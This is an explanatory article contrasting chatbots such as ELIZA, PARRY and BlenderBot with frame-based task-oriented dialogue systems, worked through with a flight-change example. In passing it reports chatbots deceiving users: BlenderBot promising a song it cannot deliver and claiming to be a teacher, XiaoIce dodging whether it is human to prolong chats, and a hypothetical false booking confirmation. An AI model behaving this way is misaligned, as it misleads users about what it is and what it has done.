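# Chatbots and task-oriented dialogue systems: imitating conversation versus extracting meaning

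## Two aims for a program that talks

Chatbots and task-oriented dialogue systems are computer programs that people use by typing or speaking in ordinary language. A chatbot, in the technical sense, is designed to imitate human conversation. A task-oriented dialogue system converses to complete a defined task, such as setting an alarm, finding a restaurant or changing a flight. Histories of chatbots usually start with ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist. The usual design of task-oriented systems comes from GUS, a 1977 travel-planning system, and later became dominant in industry.

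*Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a chapter of a standard textbook on language processing, makes the same distinction. It describes task-oriented systems as relying on a frame, a data structure that lists what the program has to find out from the user, such as when an alarm should ring. Chatbots, in its account, mimic the longer and looser conversations people have with one another.

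In popular usage, "chatbot" also covers task-oriented dialogue systems, as Jurafsky and Martin (2021) noted in an earlier draft of *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*. For example, a bank's "chatbot" that reports a balance or blocks a lost card is by design a task-oriented dialogue system. Pereira, Coheur and colleagues (2016), in *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication*, pointed to a website with more than 160 terms that people use as synonyms for "chatbot".

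Designers measure success differently for the two aims. Richard Wallace built A.L.I.C.E., a widely copied chatbot of 1995, to keep people talking for as long as possible without realising they were talking to a machine. Amazon's Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams, similarly aimed for a coherent and engaging 20-minute conversation, with an average user rating of at least 4 out of 5. A program that carries out tasks, such as setting alarms, should finish much sooner. Designers usually measure its task success rate, the share of attempts in which it booked the right flight or put the right event in the calendar. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, also measure the seconds and turns a dialogue takes, with fewer being better.

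### Klüwer's comparison

The two kinds of program were also built differently. Before neural networks, a typical chatbot cleaned up the user's words, compared them with stored patterns and returned the reply attached to the pattern that fitted. Research dialogue systems had two further parts, one that worked out what the user was asking for and one that chose the next step. Tina Klüwer, of the German research centre DFKI, compared the two approaches in *From Chatbots to Dialogue Systems* (2011). She wrote that the main disadvantage of chatbots was their "dependency on huge amounts of inflexible language data", and proposed borrowing methods from computational linguistics, which dialogue systems already used.

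In *An Evaluation of the Chat and Knowledge Delivery Components*, Schumaker, Ginsburg and colleagues tested A.L.I.C.E. on 257 students at the University of Arizona. The program's standard set had 23,735 conversational entries, each pairing a pattern with a reply. Wallace's earlier work suggested that a subset of 3,892 entries would be enough to answer about 65% of what people typed. The other 19,843 were meant to handle the rest, but did not cover all of it. Students corrected roughly one reply in five.

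One exchange from the study shows where the inflexibility comes from. A student asked "What is it like?" and added that, as a very emotional person, they could not imagine having no emotions. The first sentence matched the pattern "What is *", in which the asterisk stands for any words. The program returned the stored reply, "Do you think I should know that?", and then echoed the student's second sentence with "I am" changed to "You are". Nothing in the entry depended on what "it" referred to. Adding entries helps only with wordings that someone has anticipated.

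Extracting meaning avoids some of this. "Can I fly on the 13th instead?", "I'd like to bring my trip forward a day" and "any chance of leaving on the Wednesday?" share almost no words, but a dialogue system can reduce all three to one request, a change of flight with a new date. Most such systems still need a lot of language data too, because they learn the reduction from training sentences that people have labelled by hand. But the labelled parts can be recombined, so a system that has learned to pick out a date can do so in a sentence about any flight.

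### Aim and method are separate choices

Schumaker and colleagues described simple systems like A.L.I.C.E. as ones that "seek to mimic conversation rather than understand it", and Pereira and colleagues adopted the phrase as their definition of a chatbot. The definition makes one claim about a chatbot's aim, which is to converse rather than complete a task, and another about its method, which is to match surface wording without building a representation of meaning. The two often go together, but systems exist for all four combinations of aim and method.

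| | Matches surface wording | Builds a representation of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Aim: talk | A.L.I.C.E. (1995), with stored patterns and stored replies | Chip Vivant (Loebner Prize winner, 2012), with a grammatical parser and a store of common-sense facts |
| Aim: task | Nuance's automatic banking system, with fixed prompts and a set of accepted words at each | GUS (1977), which turned travel requests into a structured record of the trip |

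The banking system, from the speech-recognition company Nuance, is in effect a spoken menu. Its designers planned every path through the conversation in advance. At each point the program plays a prompt, accepts or rejects particular words and phrases, and moves on. This design can complete a task reliably without analysing sentences, as long as the menu includes what the customer wants.

Chip Vivant won the 2012 Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the program whose conversation seemed most human. Yet its developer, Mohan Embar, wanted it to answer common-sense questions and attempt simple deductions, and he avoided the usual massive database of canned responses. The program used a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and outside sources of knowledge such as Wikipedia and OpenCyc, a database of everyday facts. It could answer whether an orange or the moon is larger.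 Pereira and colleagues concluded that Chip Vivant was not a chatbot by their definition, even though it had won the best-known chatbot contest. This is a good reason to distinguish a program's aim from its method.

The social aim is clearer in Chirpy Cardinal, a program that Amazon Alexa users could chat with for as long as they liked during the 2019 Alexa Prize. *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, its designers' paper about it, lists language understanding first among the things such a program must do well, before emotional engagement and memory.

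A single program can also have both aims. *Talking NPCs in a Virtual Game World* (Klüwer, Adolphs and colleagues, 2010) describes KomParse, which was built for characters in the online world Twinity and combined task dialogues and question answering with "robust chatbot-like chitchat". There is some evidence that users like the mixture. In the Arizona experiment, one version of A.L.I.C.E. had only conversational entries, another had 298 entries on telecommunications and reduced small talk, and a third had the telecommunications entries and the full conversational set. Students were most satisfied with the third version's replies. The evidence is modest because each version went to a different section of an introductory course and the students rated their own half-hour sessions.

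### What engineers mean by "understanding"

Natural language understanding (NLU) is the engineering step that maps a user's words to a structured representation a program can act on. The name suggests more, but engineers can use it without taking a position on whether any program comprehends what people tell it, a question on which philosophers disagree.

The textbook example is the request "Show me morning flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday". NLU extracts three things from it. The domain is the general subject, here air travel. The intent is what the user wants done, here showing flights. The slots are the pieces of information the task needs: Boston as the origin, San Francisco as the destination, Tuesday as the day and morning as the time. A program can search a timetable with this record but not with the original sentence.

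NLU can be very crude. Jurafsky and Martin give a handwritten rule that recognises a request for an alarm by looking for phrases such as "wake me up", "set an alarm" or "get me up". This is surface matching, much as in A.L.I.C.E., so it does not fit neatly in the right-hand column of the table. But A.L.I.C.E. uses a match to produce a sentence for the user to read, whereas the alarm program uses it to produce a label that other software treats as an instruction. The label also makes mistakes easier to find. If a user asks for a meeting at 10:30 and the record contains 11:30, anyone who compares the two can see that NLU has failed, and in which slot.

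### How conversation works between people

A record of a single sentence still leaves out much of what a conversation involves. In *Conversation and its Structure*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show what else is involved by analyzing a telephone call in which a client in Pittsburgh books a trip to Seattle through a human travel agent.

The call consists of turns, single contributions that alternate between the speakers and range from one word to several sentences. When the agent begins to list return flights, the client interrupts to ask what day of the week the 15th is. A spoken system in the agent's place would have to stop talking at that moment. It would also have to detect when the client had finished, which is difficult because people pause in the middle of turns.

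Each utterance is also an action, which linguists call a speech act. Jurafsky and Martin use four classes of speech act. Constatives state that something is the case, directives are attempts to get the hearer to do something, commissives commit the speaker to a future action, and acknowledgments express an attitude towards the hearer, as in thanks or an apology. The client's opening statement about needing to travel in May is a constative. The agent's question about which day is a directive because it calls for an answer.

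Instead of giving a travel day, the client mentions a meeting from the 12th to the 15th, and the agent has to infer that the client mentions it because it fixes the dates of the trip. The inference is sound, since the client later picks an early-evening flight on the 11th. Speakers leave out a lot in this way and expect the hearer to supply it. The hearer has to take care even with plain words. When the client learns that the 15th is a Friday, they consider staying "an extra day til Sunday", which is two days by the calendar.

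Throughout the call, both people check that they have understood each other, a process called conversational grounding. The agent repeats "in May" when asking for the day, starts the next question with "And" to show that the previous answer was heard, and says "On the 11th?" before reading out the flight. In 1989, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer ranked such signals by strength. Continuing to pay attention is the weakest, a nod or an "uh-huh" is in the middle, and repeating the other person's words exactly is the strongest. Machines that don't use language can give similar signals, such as a lift button that lights up to show that the press has registered.

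Initiative is control over where the conversation goes. The agent has it at first, asking for the city and departure time, and then the client takes it over by asking about non-stop flights and days of the week. This back-and-forth, called mixed initiative, is normal between people but hard for programs. In the spoken menu, the system always has the initiative. Jurafsky and Martin find that dialogue systems built on large language models come much closer to the human pattern, but often still switch initiative unnaturally.

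### Large language models and the old division

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next word or piece of a word from what comes before it, using very large amounts of text. Developers then tune it on examples of instructions and answers so that it follows requests and holds a conversation. In *Introduction*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) put the number of these examples in the hundreds of thousands.

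LLMs have made the textbook division harder to draw. In January 2025 Jurafsky and Martin still contrasted ChatGPT, which can carry on long unstructured conversations, with Siri and Alexa, which they called "generally frame-based", though they noted that modern systems draw on both designs. By August 2026 the table of contents of their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), no longer included a chapter on chatbots and dialogue systems. Frame-based systems had moved to a web appendix, and a chapter on agents, programs that act as well as talk, was listed but not yet written.

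### A request to change a flight

Suppose a traveller with a flight booked for 14 May writes to the airline: "Can I go a day earlier, as long as it costs under $50?" Most people would find the message clear, but a correct response requires five things.

- The booking. The message contains no flight number and no date, so the program has to find the traveller's reservation before it can do anything else.
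- The new date. "A day earlier" means 13 May only in relation to the booking.
- The fee limit. The cost must be below $50, so a charge of exactly $50 is too much. It is less clear whether "it" covers only the airline's change fee or also any difference in fare. The safe course is to compare the total, or to ask.
- A price check. The program needs the current price of a seat on 13 May from the airline's own records. General knowledge about airlines cannot supply it.
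- An action. If the price is within the limit, the booking has to change. If it is not, the booking has to stay as it is, and the traveller needs to know.

The last item depends on which speech act the traveller has performed. "Can I" may introduce a question about what is possible or a polite instruction to go ahead. A program that treats a question as an instruction will change the booking of someone who was only asking. It takes one more turn to ask first, "A seat on 13 May would cost $45 in total. Shall I change your booking?" That reply also provides grounding, because the traveller can see the date and the price and correct either one. "Of course, you're all set for the 13th!" would read just as naturally, but if no software had changed the booking, the traveller would arrive at the airport with a ticket for the following day.

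## How chatbots keep a conversation going

ELIZA would have replied to the traveller who asked "Can I go a day earlier, as long as it costs under $50?" Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who wrote ELIZA, published its procedure and the full set of rules for imitating a psychotherapist, so anyone can work out the reply by hand.

### ELIZA's procedure

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, separated the program from its script. The script is a list of keywords, each with its own patterns and reply templates. The program could run any such script, and Welsh and German ones already existed. The therapist comes from a script with the name DOCTOR. For each message the program takes these steps:

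1. It reads the words from left to right, looking for keywords and swapping first and second person as it goes, so that "I" becomes "you" and "my" becomes "your". At the first comma or full stop after a keyword, it deletes the rest of the message.
2. It picks the keyword with the highest rank, a number that the script's author sets. Keywords without a number count as 0, and the earliest keyword wins a tie.
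3. It tries that keyword's patterns in order until one fits. In a pattern, the symbol 0 stands for any number of words. The pattern also cuts the sentence into numbered parts.
4. It copies one or more of those parts into a reply template. Most patterns have several templates, which the program uses in rotation.
5. If it has found no keyword, it prints either a reply that it stored earlier or an all-purpose remark such as "PLEASE GO ON".

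The traveller has to leave out the question mark, because on MIT's system that character deleted the line. "Can" and "I" are both keywords of rank 0, so the program uses "can", which comes first. It deletes the text after the comma, "as long as it costs under $50", and changes "I" to "you", leaving "can you go a day earlier". The first pattern for "can" requires the words "can I", so it doesn't match. The second, (0 CAN YOU 0), matches, and its fourth part is "go a day earlier". The first template then produces "WHETHER OR NOT YOU CAN GO A DAY EARLIER DEPENDS ON YOU MORE THAN ON ME".

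This would be a shrewd answer from a therapist. It is grammatical and on the subject, and it repeats the traveller's own words, which is the strongest signal of understanding on Clark and Schaefer's scale. But ELIZA has only copied those words. It has not found the booking, worked out the date or checked a price, and it has dropped the price limit. An absurd request phrased the same way would get the same reply, with the absurd part copied in. If the traveller kept typing the same request, the next three replies would be "DO YOU WANT TO BE ABLE TO GO A DAY EARLIER", "PERHAPS YOU DON'T WANT TO GO A DAY EARLIER" and "WHY DO YOU ASK".

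Ranking makes the replies seem more perceptive. A reply to "I know everybody laughed at me" would be dull if it were built on "I". Weizenbaum reasoned that people who talk about "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind, so the published script gives "everybody" a rank of 2 (the textbook's account has 5). The first reply in the rotation is "REALLY, EVERYBODY", and a later one includes "ANYONE IN PARTICULAR". "Computer" and "machine" have the highest rank in the script, 50, so a traveller who typed "my computer won't show the booking" would get the reply "DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU".

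The stored replies come from sentences in which "my" is the top keyword. If the traveller types "My flight leaves on the wrong day", the program answers "YOUR FLIGHT LEAVES ON THE WRONG DAY" and also saves a second reply. If the traveller then types "Please help", which contains no keyword, the program may print the saved reply, "DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT YOUR FLIGHT LEAVES ON THE WRONG DAY". The program would have printed the same line after any message without a keyword, even though the line seems to connect the traveller's two messages.

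Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA chose at random among four templates for the saved reply, and that "a certain counting mechanism" determined when to use the reply. Anthony Hay, a programmer who has recreated ELIZA, found a different rule for choosing the template in the original code, which had been missing for decades. He writes in *A Certain Counting Mechanism* that the choice depends on a number the program computes from the last word the user typed.

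Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* how they got an early version of the program running again on a simulated 1960s computer. It reproduced Weizenbaum's best-known published conversation almost exactly. They also added a rule for "hi" and then typed "hi to all my friends". The program replied "YOUR FRIENDS", because "my" had a higher priority than "hi". This version crashes when the input contains a number, as in "you are 999 today", so a traveller who mentioned $50 might have got no reply.

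### Why a psychotherapist

Weizenbaum modelled the script on Rogerian therapists, who draw patients out by reflecting their statements back to them. In such an interview, he wrote, one party can pretend to know "almost nothing of the real world". When a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, and works out what it might be, rather than concluding that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum therefore didn't have to store facts about boats or anything else the patient might bring up. The script does contain a few assumptions about people, such as a list of family members that can trigger "TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY".

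An airline customer makes no such allowance. If a booking clerk said "Tell me about flights", the customer would ask for somebody else.

Weizenbaum's purpose in creating the illusion is less clear. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that he never set out to invent the chatbot, and built ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret one another in conversation. The 1966 paper gives this some support by proposing experiments in which people believe that a person in another room is typing the replies, while the researchers gradually make the program worse to see when they stop believing it.

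Weizenbaum acknowledged that one of ELIZA's principal objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding. A program meant to learn from people would have to reveal its misunderstandings so they would know what to correct. Hay compared early drafts of the script with the published one and saw the concealment improve step by step. For example, five keywords in the published script have a rule that abandons the keyword and tries the next one in the sentence, which the early version of the program could not do.

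### PARRY's fear and anger

PARRY was a program that simulated a paranoid patient. Colby, Weber and Hilf built it at Stanford to test a theory of paranoia and described it in *Artificial Paranoia* (1971). The patient was a 28-year-old post-office clerk who had quarrelled with a bookmaker and feared that gangsters would take revenge.

An interviewer typed one sentence at a time. The program scanned it for suggestions that the patient was mentally ill, then for references to the delusion, for sensitive subjects such as the patient's looks or family, and for topics that led towards the delusion, such as horse racing. What it found changed three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust. Threats raised fear and insults raised anger, on a scale from 0 to 20, by this rule:

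new level = old level + rise × (20 − old level)

An insult with a rise of 0.5 would take anger from 0 to 10, and a second one immediately afterwards would take it to 15. After each exchange, anger fell by 1 and fear by 0.3, so an insult affected the tone of the next several replies. Mistrust fell by only 0.05, and each provocation raised the level it could fall back to. The program then chose a ready-made sentence from a list that suited the interviewer's remark and the three numbers. When anger was high and fear and mistrust were moderate, it might reply, "Do you know what you are doing?"

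These numbers give PARRY a record that carries over from one turn to the next, which ELIZA lacks. But the record describes the imaginary patient's mood and contains almost nothing about what the interviewer wants, so ordinary questions were PARRY's weak point. When one interviewer asked "How do you like the hospital?", it replied "I don't communicate very much with others." When it recognised nothing in the input, it could ask what the interviewer meant, continue with the current topic or return to its delusion. Colby and colleagues noted that this would usually pass for the rigid thinking of a paranoid patient. ELIZA's failures were similarly easy to excuse because it played a therapist.

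Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, gave psychiatrists two transcripts each, one of an interview with a real patient and one of an interview with PARRY, and asked them which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right, as were 32 of 67 computer scientists. Guessing would produce about the same results. But the judges could not ask questions, and the psychiatrists who had conducted the interviews did not know that one of their patients was a program. Colby and Hilf wrote that PARRY would fail a stricter test in which informed experts did the interviewing.

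### AIML and ChatScript

Later designers kept ELIZA's method and made it easier to write rules in bulk. A.L.I.C.E.'s rules are written in AIML, a markup language that Richard Wallace designed for the purpose. A rule can send the program to another rule instead of giving a stored reply, so an author can treat "Do you know what * is" as "What is *" and write only one answer for both. A rule can also depend on the program's previous line, so that "yes" gets one response after a question about films and another after a question about pets.

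AIML still fails when a sentence matches a pattern but means something the pattern's writer did not anticipate, as "What is it like?" did in the Arizona study.

ChatScript, by the programmer Bruce Wilcox, organises rules by topic. Its patterns can refer to whole sets of words, so a single rule could cover "change my flight", "swap my ticket" and "move my trip". This comes close to recognising an intent, but a chatbot uses the match to choose another line of conversation, perhaps "Plans never last, do they? Where are you off to?" Authors also write lines for the program to volunteer when the user leaves an opening, and follow-ups that apply only immediately after a particular line. The writing can be good, but the program cannot respond sensibly once the user says something its author did not prepare for.

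### Replies from other people's conversations

Handwriting thousands of replies is slow, so some designers had programs reuse what people had already said to each other. The sources include telephone calls, film scripts and social media. In the retrieval method, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the program treats the user's message as a search query. It turns the message and every stored line into lists of numbers, q and r, in which each number reflects how often a word occurs and how rare it is in general. It then returns the line with the highest score:

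score = (q · r) / (|q| |r|)

The score is high when the two texts share distinctive words. The line most similar to a question is often the same question, so the chatbot may repeat the question instead of answering it. A variant avoids this by finding the stored message most like the user's and returning what the other person said next. Newer systems compare texts with neural networks, which can match sentences that have few words in common.

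Retrieved replies are fluent because people wrote them, but those people were writing to someone else. If the closest match to the traveller's message came from another customer's conversation, the reply might be "Done, you're on the morning flight", which was true for that customer. The replies also depend on which texts the chatbot retrieves them from. One early system, COBOT, took its replies from a collection that included the Unabomber's manifesto, articles on alien abduction and the script of *The Big Lebowski*.

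Neural generators write a new reply one word at a time, choosing each word according to how likely it is given the conversation and the reply so far. Early versions often produced "I'm OK" or "I don't know", which are likely answers to almost anything and tend to end the conversation. Designers responded with methods that favour variety and with a minimum length for replies. Google's Meena and Facebook's BlenderBot, both from 2020, are neural generators. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot from Microsoft, both generates replies and retrieves sentences from news articles and public lectures.

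A conversation with BlenderBot in the textbook shows where generation fails. A user asks for a song, and BlenderBot offers one about baking. When the user accepts, it replies that it will "get it to you by the end of the day" and follows with a question about what else the user likes to do. When the user asks for the song now, the reply is a request for a few days: "I'm a teacher, so I don't have much free time." When the user presses for the lyrics, BlenderBot gives one line, "Baking is my favorite thing to do in the world", and when asked for the chorus, it repeats the line in capitals.

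Each reply is something a person might say in that position. But BlenderBot only produces text when someone writes to it, so it can't compose a song in the afternoon and send it that evening. In speech act terms, it has issued a commissive, a promise, that it can't keep. The teaching job is also fictional. It may have come from the training data, since developers of such systems often pay people to converse as invented characters. A program trained to continue conversations learns that people make promises and excuses, and where in a conversation they tend to make them, but the training doesn't require what the program says about itself to be true.

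### Changing the subject and other tricks

The internals of these programs differ greatly, but their designers used many of the same techniques to reduce what a program needs to know.

One way a chatbot can keep a conversation going is to steer it towards subjects it has scripts for. Chirpy Cardinal, the Alexa Prize chatbot, had separate components for different kinds of reply and a ranking system that selected which one to use next. Some components used neural models, but those for films and music followed a script. For example, they might ask for the user's opinion of an actor and then offer a fun fact. The more time the user spends on such subjects, the fewer unscripted replies the program has to produce.

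Chatbots can also keep a conversation going by deflecting questions. When a user asked XiaoIce whether it was human, it answered that the user would find out "after chatting with me more". The user then asked whether it was an AI chatbot, and it replied "So what? I won't be indifferent to you." The first reply gives the user a reason to keep talking.

A persona makes odd replies easier to excuse. Jurafsky and Martin observe that most chatbots built to pass for human use a setting where ignorance looks natural, as it does in therapy. BlenderBot's teacher persona partly serves the same purpose, because a lack of free time is a believable reason for having no song.

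A chatbot can keep a conversation going by replying with a question, which leaves the user to supply the content. Human agents also ask questions, but they use the answers. A travel agent who asks "What day in May?" needs the day to find a flight. ELIZA discards almost everything the user types once it has replied, so its questions only prolong the conversation.

All of these techniques are a nuisance to a traveller who needs to change a flight. They are much less objectionable in conversation for its own sake, and people use most of them in small talk.

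### What the designers measured

Designers judged these systems mainly by how long people talked to them and how human or enjoyable the conversation seemed. Microsoft's team measured XiaoIce by the average number of turns per session, which it reported as 23. The Alexa Prize combined conversation length with users' ratings. Colby and Hilf used a version of the Turing test, asking whether experts could tell a program from a patient.

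Google's researchers wanted a score that was more exact, and introduced the sensibleness and specificity average with Meena. Human raters look at each reply and decide whether it makes sense in the conversation. If it does, they decide whether it is also specific to what came before. When someone mentions loving tennis, "That's nice" is sensible but would suit almost any remark, while a comment about a favourite player is specific as well. The score is the average of the two percentages:

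score = (% sensible + % specific) / 2

On the Sensibleness and Specificity Average, the safe, dull answers that early generators produced lose points for specificity, as would ELIZA's "PLEASE GO ON". The best version of Meena scored 79% overall, and people scored 86%.

A rater using this test could give full marks to BlenderBot's reply about the song, "give me a few days, I'm a teacher", because it is specific and makes sense as an answer to an impatient request. The raters' two questions do not cover whether the speaker is a teacher or whether a song will arrive. ELIZA's reply about going a day earlier would probably score well too, at least with a rater who did not know that the traveller was writing to an airline.

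A conversation can be long because the user is enjoying it or because they are stuck. A traveller who types the same request four times and gets four different replies from ELIZA has a longer conversation than one whose flight is changed at the first attempt. User ratings catch some of these failures, since people who are stuck are likely to give low marks, but they miss errors that users haven't noticed. Someone who believes a false confirmation may give the system five stars before discovering the error at the airport.

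These measures are reasonable for a program meant as company or entertainment, because its designers promised an enjoyable conversation. Such a program also has the advantage that users can bring up any subject, including ones nobody prepared for, and are almost never told that it can't help. A program that only changes flights has to turn away users who ask about anything else. BlenderBot's user never got a proper song, but still replied "Wow, sounds like a bop" when the chorus repeated the same line.

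## How task-oriented systems build and check a request

Before an airline's software can act on "Can I go a day earlier, as long as it costs under $50?", another program has to turn the sentence into a record that contains a date and a price limit. Task-oriented dialogue systems traditionally do this in four steps. Teng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAINSTOD*, write each step as a function. In simplified form:

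- meaning of the message = NLU(message)
- dialogue state = tracker(conversation so far, previous state)
- next action = policy(conversation so far, dialogue state, database results)
- reply = generator(conversation so far, next action)

The dialogue state is the system's record of what the user has asked for so far. The dialogue policy is the rule or model that uses that record to choose the next action. Each step uses the output of earlier steps, so errors carry forward. If NLU extracts the wrong date, the tracker stores it, the policy looks up a price for that date, and the reply quotes that price in a well-formed sentence.

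### Frames

*Dialog Systems and Chatbots*, a textbook chapter, credits GUS with introducing frames in 1977. Daniel Bobrow and colleagues built the system at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Commercial use began around 2010 with phone assistants such as Apple's Siri.

The designer of a frame decides in advance what the program has to find out, what type of value each slot accepts and what to ask when a slot is empty. A frame for changing a flight might have five slots:

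| Slot | Type of value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| booking | a reservation in the airline's records | "What is your booking reference?" |
| travellers | names on the booking | "Is the change for everyone on the booking?" |
| new_date | a date | "What day would you like to fly?" |
| departure_time | a time or part of the day | "What time of day would suit you?" |
| max_cost | an amount of money | "Is there a limit on what you want to pay?" |

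Slot types prevent some mistakes, since a date slot cannot hold "Boston". Jurafsky and Martin point out that a very simple dialogue system needs little more than a frame of typed slots and a program that fills it. The program asks questions until the slots are full, queries a database and reports the result.

The frame also limits what the system can take in. If the designer had left out max_cost, even perfect NLU would have nowhere to put "under $50", and the system might move the traveller to 13 May for $120. ELIZA lost the same condition by deleting everything after the comma. In *MultiWOZ 2.4*, Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) regard some loss of information as inevitable when people's sentences become structured records. A designer can only try to ensure that the lost information does not matter to the task.

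### From words to slots

The simplest NLU uses handwritten patterns, like the "wake me up" rule for alarms. A pattern such as "change my flight" would miss the traveller's message, which does not contain the word "flight".

Most systems instead learn from sentences that people have labelled word by word. In the usual scheme, B marks the first word of a slot's value, I marks a later word of the same value, and O marks a word outside any slot. A further label at the end of the sentence gives the domain and the intent:

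| Can | I | go | a | day | earlier | as | long | as | it | costs | under | $50 | (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | O | O | B-date | I-date | I-date | O | O | O | O | O | B-cost | I-cost | airline, change_flight |

With five slots there are eleven possible labels for each word: a B and an I for every slot, plus O. A neural network called an encoder first turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects the word and its neighbours. A second, much smaller network uses those numbers to give every label a score z, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

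P(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum runs over all the labels, so the probabilities add up to 1. The system usually chooses the most probable label. Because the encoder also processes the neighbouring words, the system can label "a day" as part of a date in "a day earlier" and leave it unlabelled in "what a day".

The labels only mark stretches of text, which other code then converts into standard values. Jurafsky and Martin describe a dictionary that lists "SF", "SFO" and "San Francisco" as the same place. For the traveller, "a day earlier" becomes 13 May and "under $50" becomes an upper limit. It makes sense for the labelled text to include "under", because "over $50" would otherwise produce the same record.

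NLU is now very accurate on familiar requests. Teng and colleagues tested their system on SNIPS, a collection of home-assistant commands with seven intents and 72 slot labels. The system identified the intent in 99.4% of sentences. Its F1 score for slots, which penalises both missed slots and false ones, was 96.8%. But it got the intent and every slot right in only 92.1% of sentences.

The last figure is lower because a request is only correct if all its parts are. If a system fills each of five slots correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent of each other, the chance that all five are right is

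0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Nearly a quarter of such requests would contain an error. To get all five slots right in 95% of requests, the system would need to be about 99% accurate on each slot.

Speech adds errors before NLU even starts. The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words actually spoken:

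word error rate = (S + I + D) / N

*Conversational Agents* (Wahde and Virgolin, 2022) reports word error rates of 5% or less on clean recordings such as audiobooks, and warns that noise and unfamiliar accents can make results considerably worse. At a 5% error rate, if errors are independent, a 13-word message like the traveller's would contain at least one error about half the time. Many of these errors would be harmless, such as a missing "as", but the measure gives them the same weight as serious ones. Wahde and Virgolin give the example of a missing "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

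### Keeping the dialogue state up to date

The traveller's account contains one booking, for 14 May, so the system can fill the first slot without asking. It replies, "A seat on 13 May would cost $45 in total. Shall I change your booking?" The traveller answers, "No, the 12th."

On its own, this answer has no clear intent, and "the 12th" could be the date of almost anything. The tracker interprets it as a reply to the system's question. To do so it uses dialogue acts, labels for what an utterance does in the conversation. A restaurant system that Jurafsky and Martin describe has acts such as inform, which gives a value, confirm, which checks one, and negate, which rejects a value and supplies the right one. The traveller's answer is a negate act with the value 12 May, so the tracker changes one slot and keeps the rest:

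| Slot | After the first message | After "No, the 12th" |
|---|---|---|
| booking | the flight on 14 May | the flight on 14 May |
| travellers | everyone on the booking | everyone on the booking |
| new_date | 13 May | 12 May |
| departure_time | any | any |
| max_cost | under $50 | under $50 |

The price limit still applies even though the traveller did not repeat it. A well-designed system discards the $45 price along with the old date, because that price was for another day.

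Zhu, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, measured how much earlier conversation helps a model identify the right slots. Their model did so 50% of the time when it received only the current turn, 64% with one earlier turn, and 72% with the whole conversation. Adding the first few turns of history brought most of the improvement.

A system is more likely to mishear a spoken correction than the original sentence. People who have just been misheard speak louder and more slowly, or exaggerate the syllables, as in "I said BAL-TI-MORE, not Boston", and speech recognisers handle this exaggerated speech worse than ordinary speech. Designers can use the change in pitch and duration as a clue that the user is correcting something. They can also use a new sentence's similarity in sound to the previous one, since the user may be repeating a misheard word.

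An explicit state makes a correction simple. Once the tracker recognises the change, it replaces 13 May with 12 May, and the database query needs only the current value. Large language models (LLMs) that work directly from the text of the conversation have no slot to overwrite. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight of them and found that after a user changed a value, both the old and the new value still influenced the model's behaviour. Four turns later, the original mention of the old value had about as much influence as the mention of the new one in four models, and more in the other four.

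### Choosing the next action

With the state up to date, the policy has to choose between asking, confirming, querying the database, acting and handing over to a person. In a handwritten policy, the rules for the flight change might be, in order:

1. If the traveller has asked for a person, or the system has failed to understand twice in a row, transfer the conversation to a member of staff.
2. If a required slot is empty, ask its question.
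3. If there is no current price for the requested date, query the database.
4. If the price is $50 or more, report it and leave the booking as it is.
5. If the price is below $50 and the traveller has not agreed to the change, ask for confirmation.
6. If the traveller has agreed, send the change to the booking software and report the result.

The fifth rule handles the ambiguity of "Can I", because the traveller sees a price and a date before the system acts. After the traveller says "No, the 12th", the third rule applies again because the system has no price for the new date.

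The rules also make failures fairly easy to trace. If the airline charges a customer $60, an engineer can check whether the state contained the limit and which rule the system applied. Wahde and Virgolin argue that such interpretability matters more as conversational systems enter areas such as bank credit and clinical decisions, where people may have a right to an explanation. For this reason, many systems with an LLM still keep fixed rules and let the model propose actions through tool calls, which are structured commands to other software.

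A system can confirm a date explicitly, by asking "You want to fly on the 12th. Is that correct?", or implicitly, by repeating it in the next question, as in "What time would you like to leave on the 12th?" Implicit confirmation is faster and closer to how the human travel agent talked, but the user has to notice an error and interrupt to correct it. With explicit confirmation the user can just answer "no", but confirming every slot this way is slow and awkward.

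Jurafsky and Martin describe a compromise for speech, in which the designer sets three thresholds for the confidence score that the recogniser usually supplies with its transcription. The system rejects an utterance that scores below the lowest threshold and asks the user to repeat it. It confirms explicitly if the score is between the lowest and middle thresholds, confirms implicitly if it is between the middle and highest, and goes ahead without confirming if it is above the highest.

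The right threshold for going ahead depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that asking the traveller a question costs 1, in time and annoyance, that a wrong change to the booking costs 20, and that asking always settles the matter. If the system is right with probability p, acting without asking has an expected cost of 20 × (1 − p). It should therefore act unasked only if

20 × (1 − p) < 1, which means p > 0.95

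Suppose asking the user to confirm a request carries a penalty of 1, and acting on a mistaken request carries a penalty of 20. If a system has filled five slots, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole request has a 77% chance of being right. Acting without asking would carry an average penalty of about 4.5, so the system should ask. In general, the confidence needed to act without asking is 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for asking to the penalty for a mistake. For displaying a timetable, a mistake might carry a penalty of 4, so 75% confidence would be enough. For buying a non-refundable ticket, where a mistake carries a penalty of 1,000, the system would need 99.9%.

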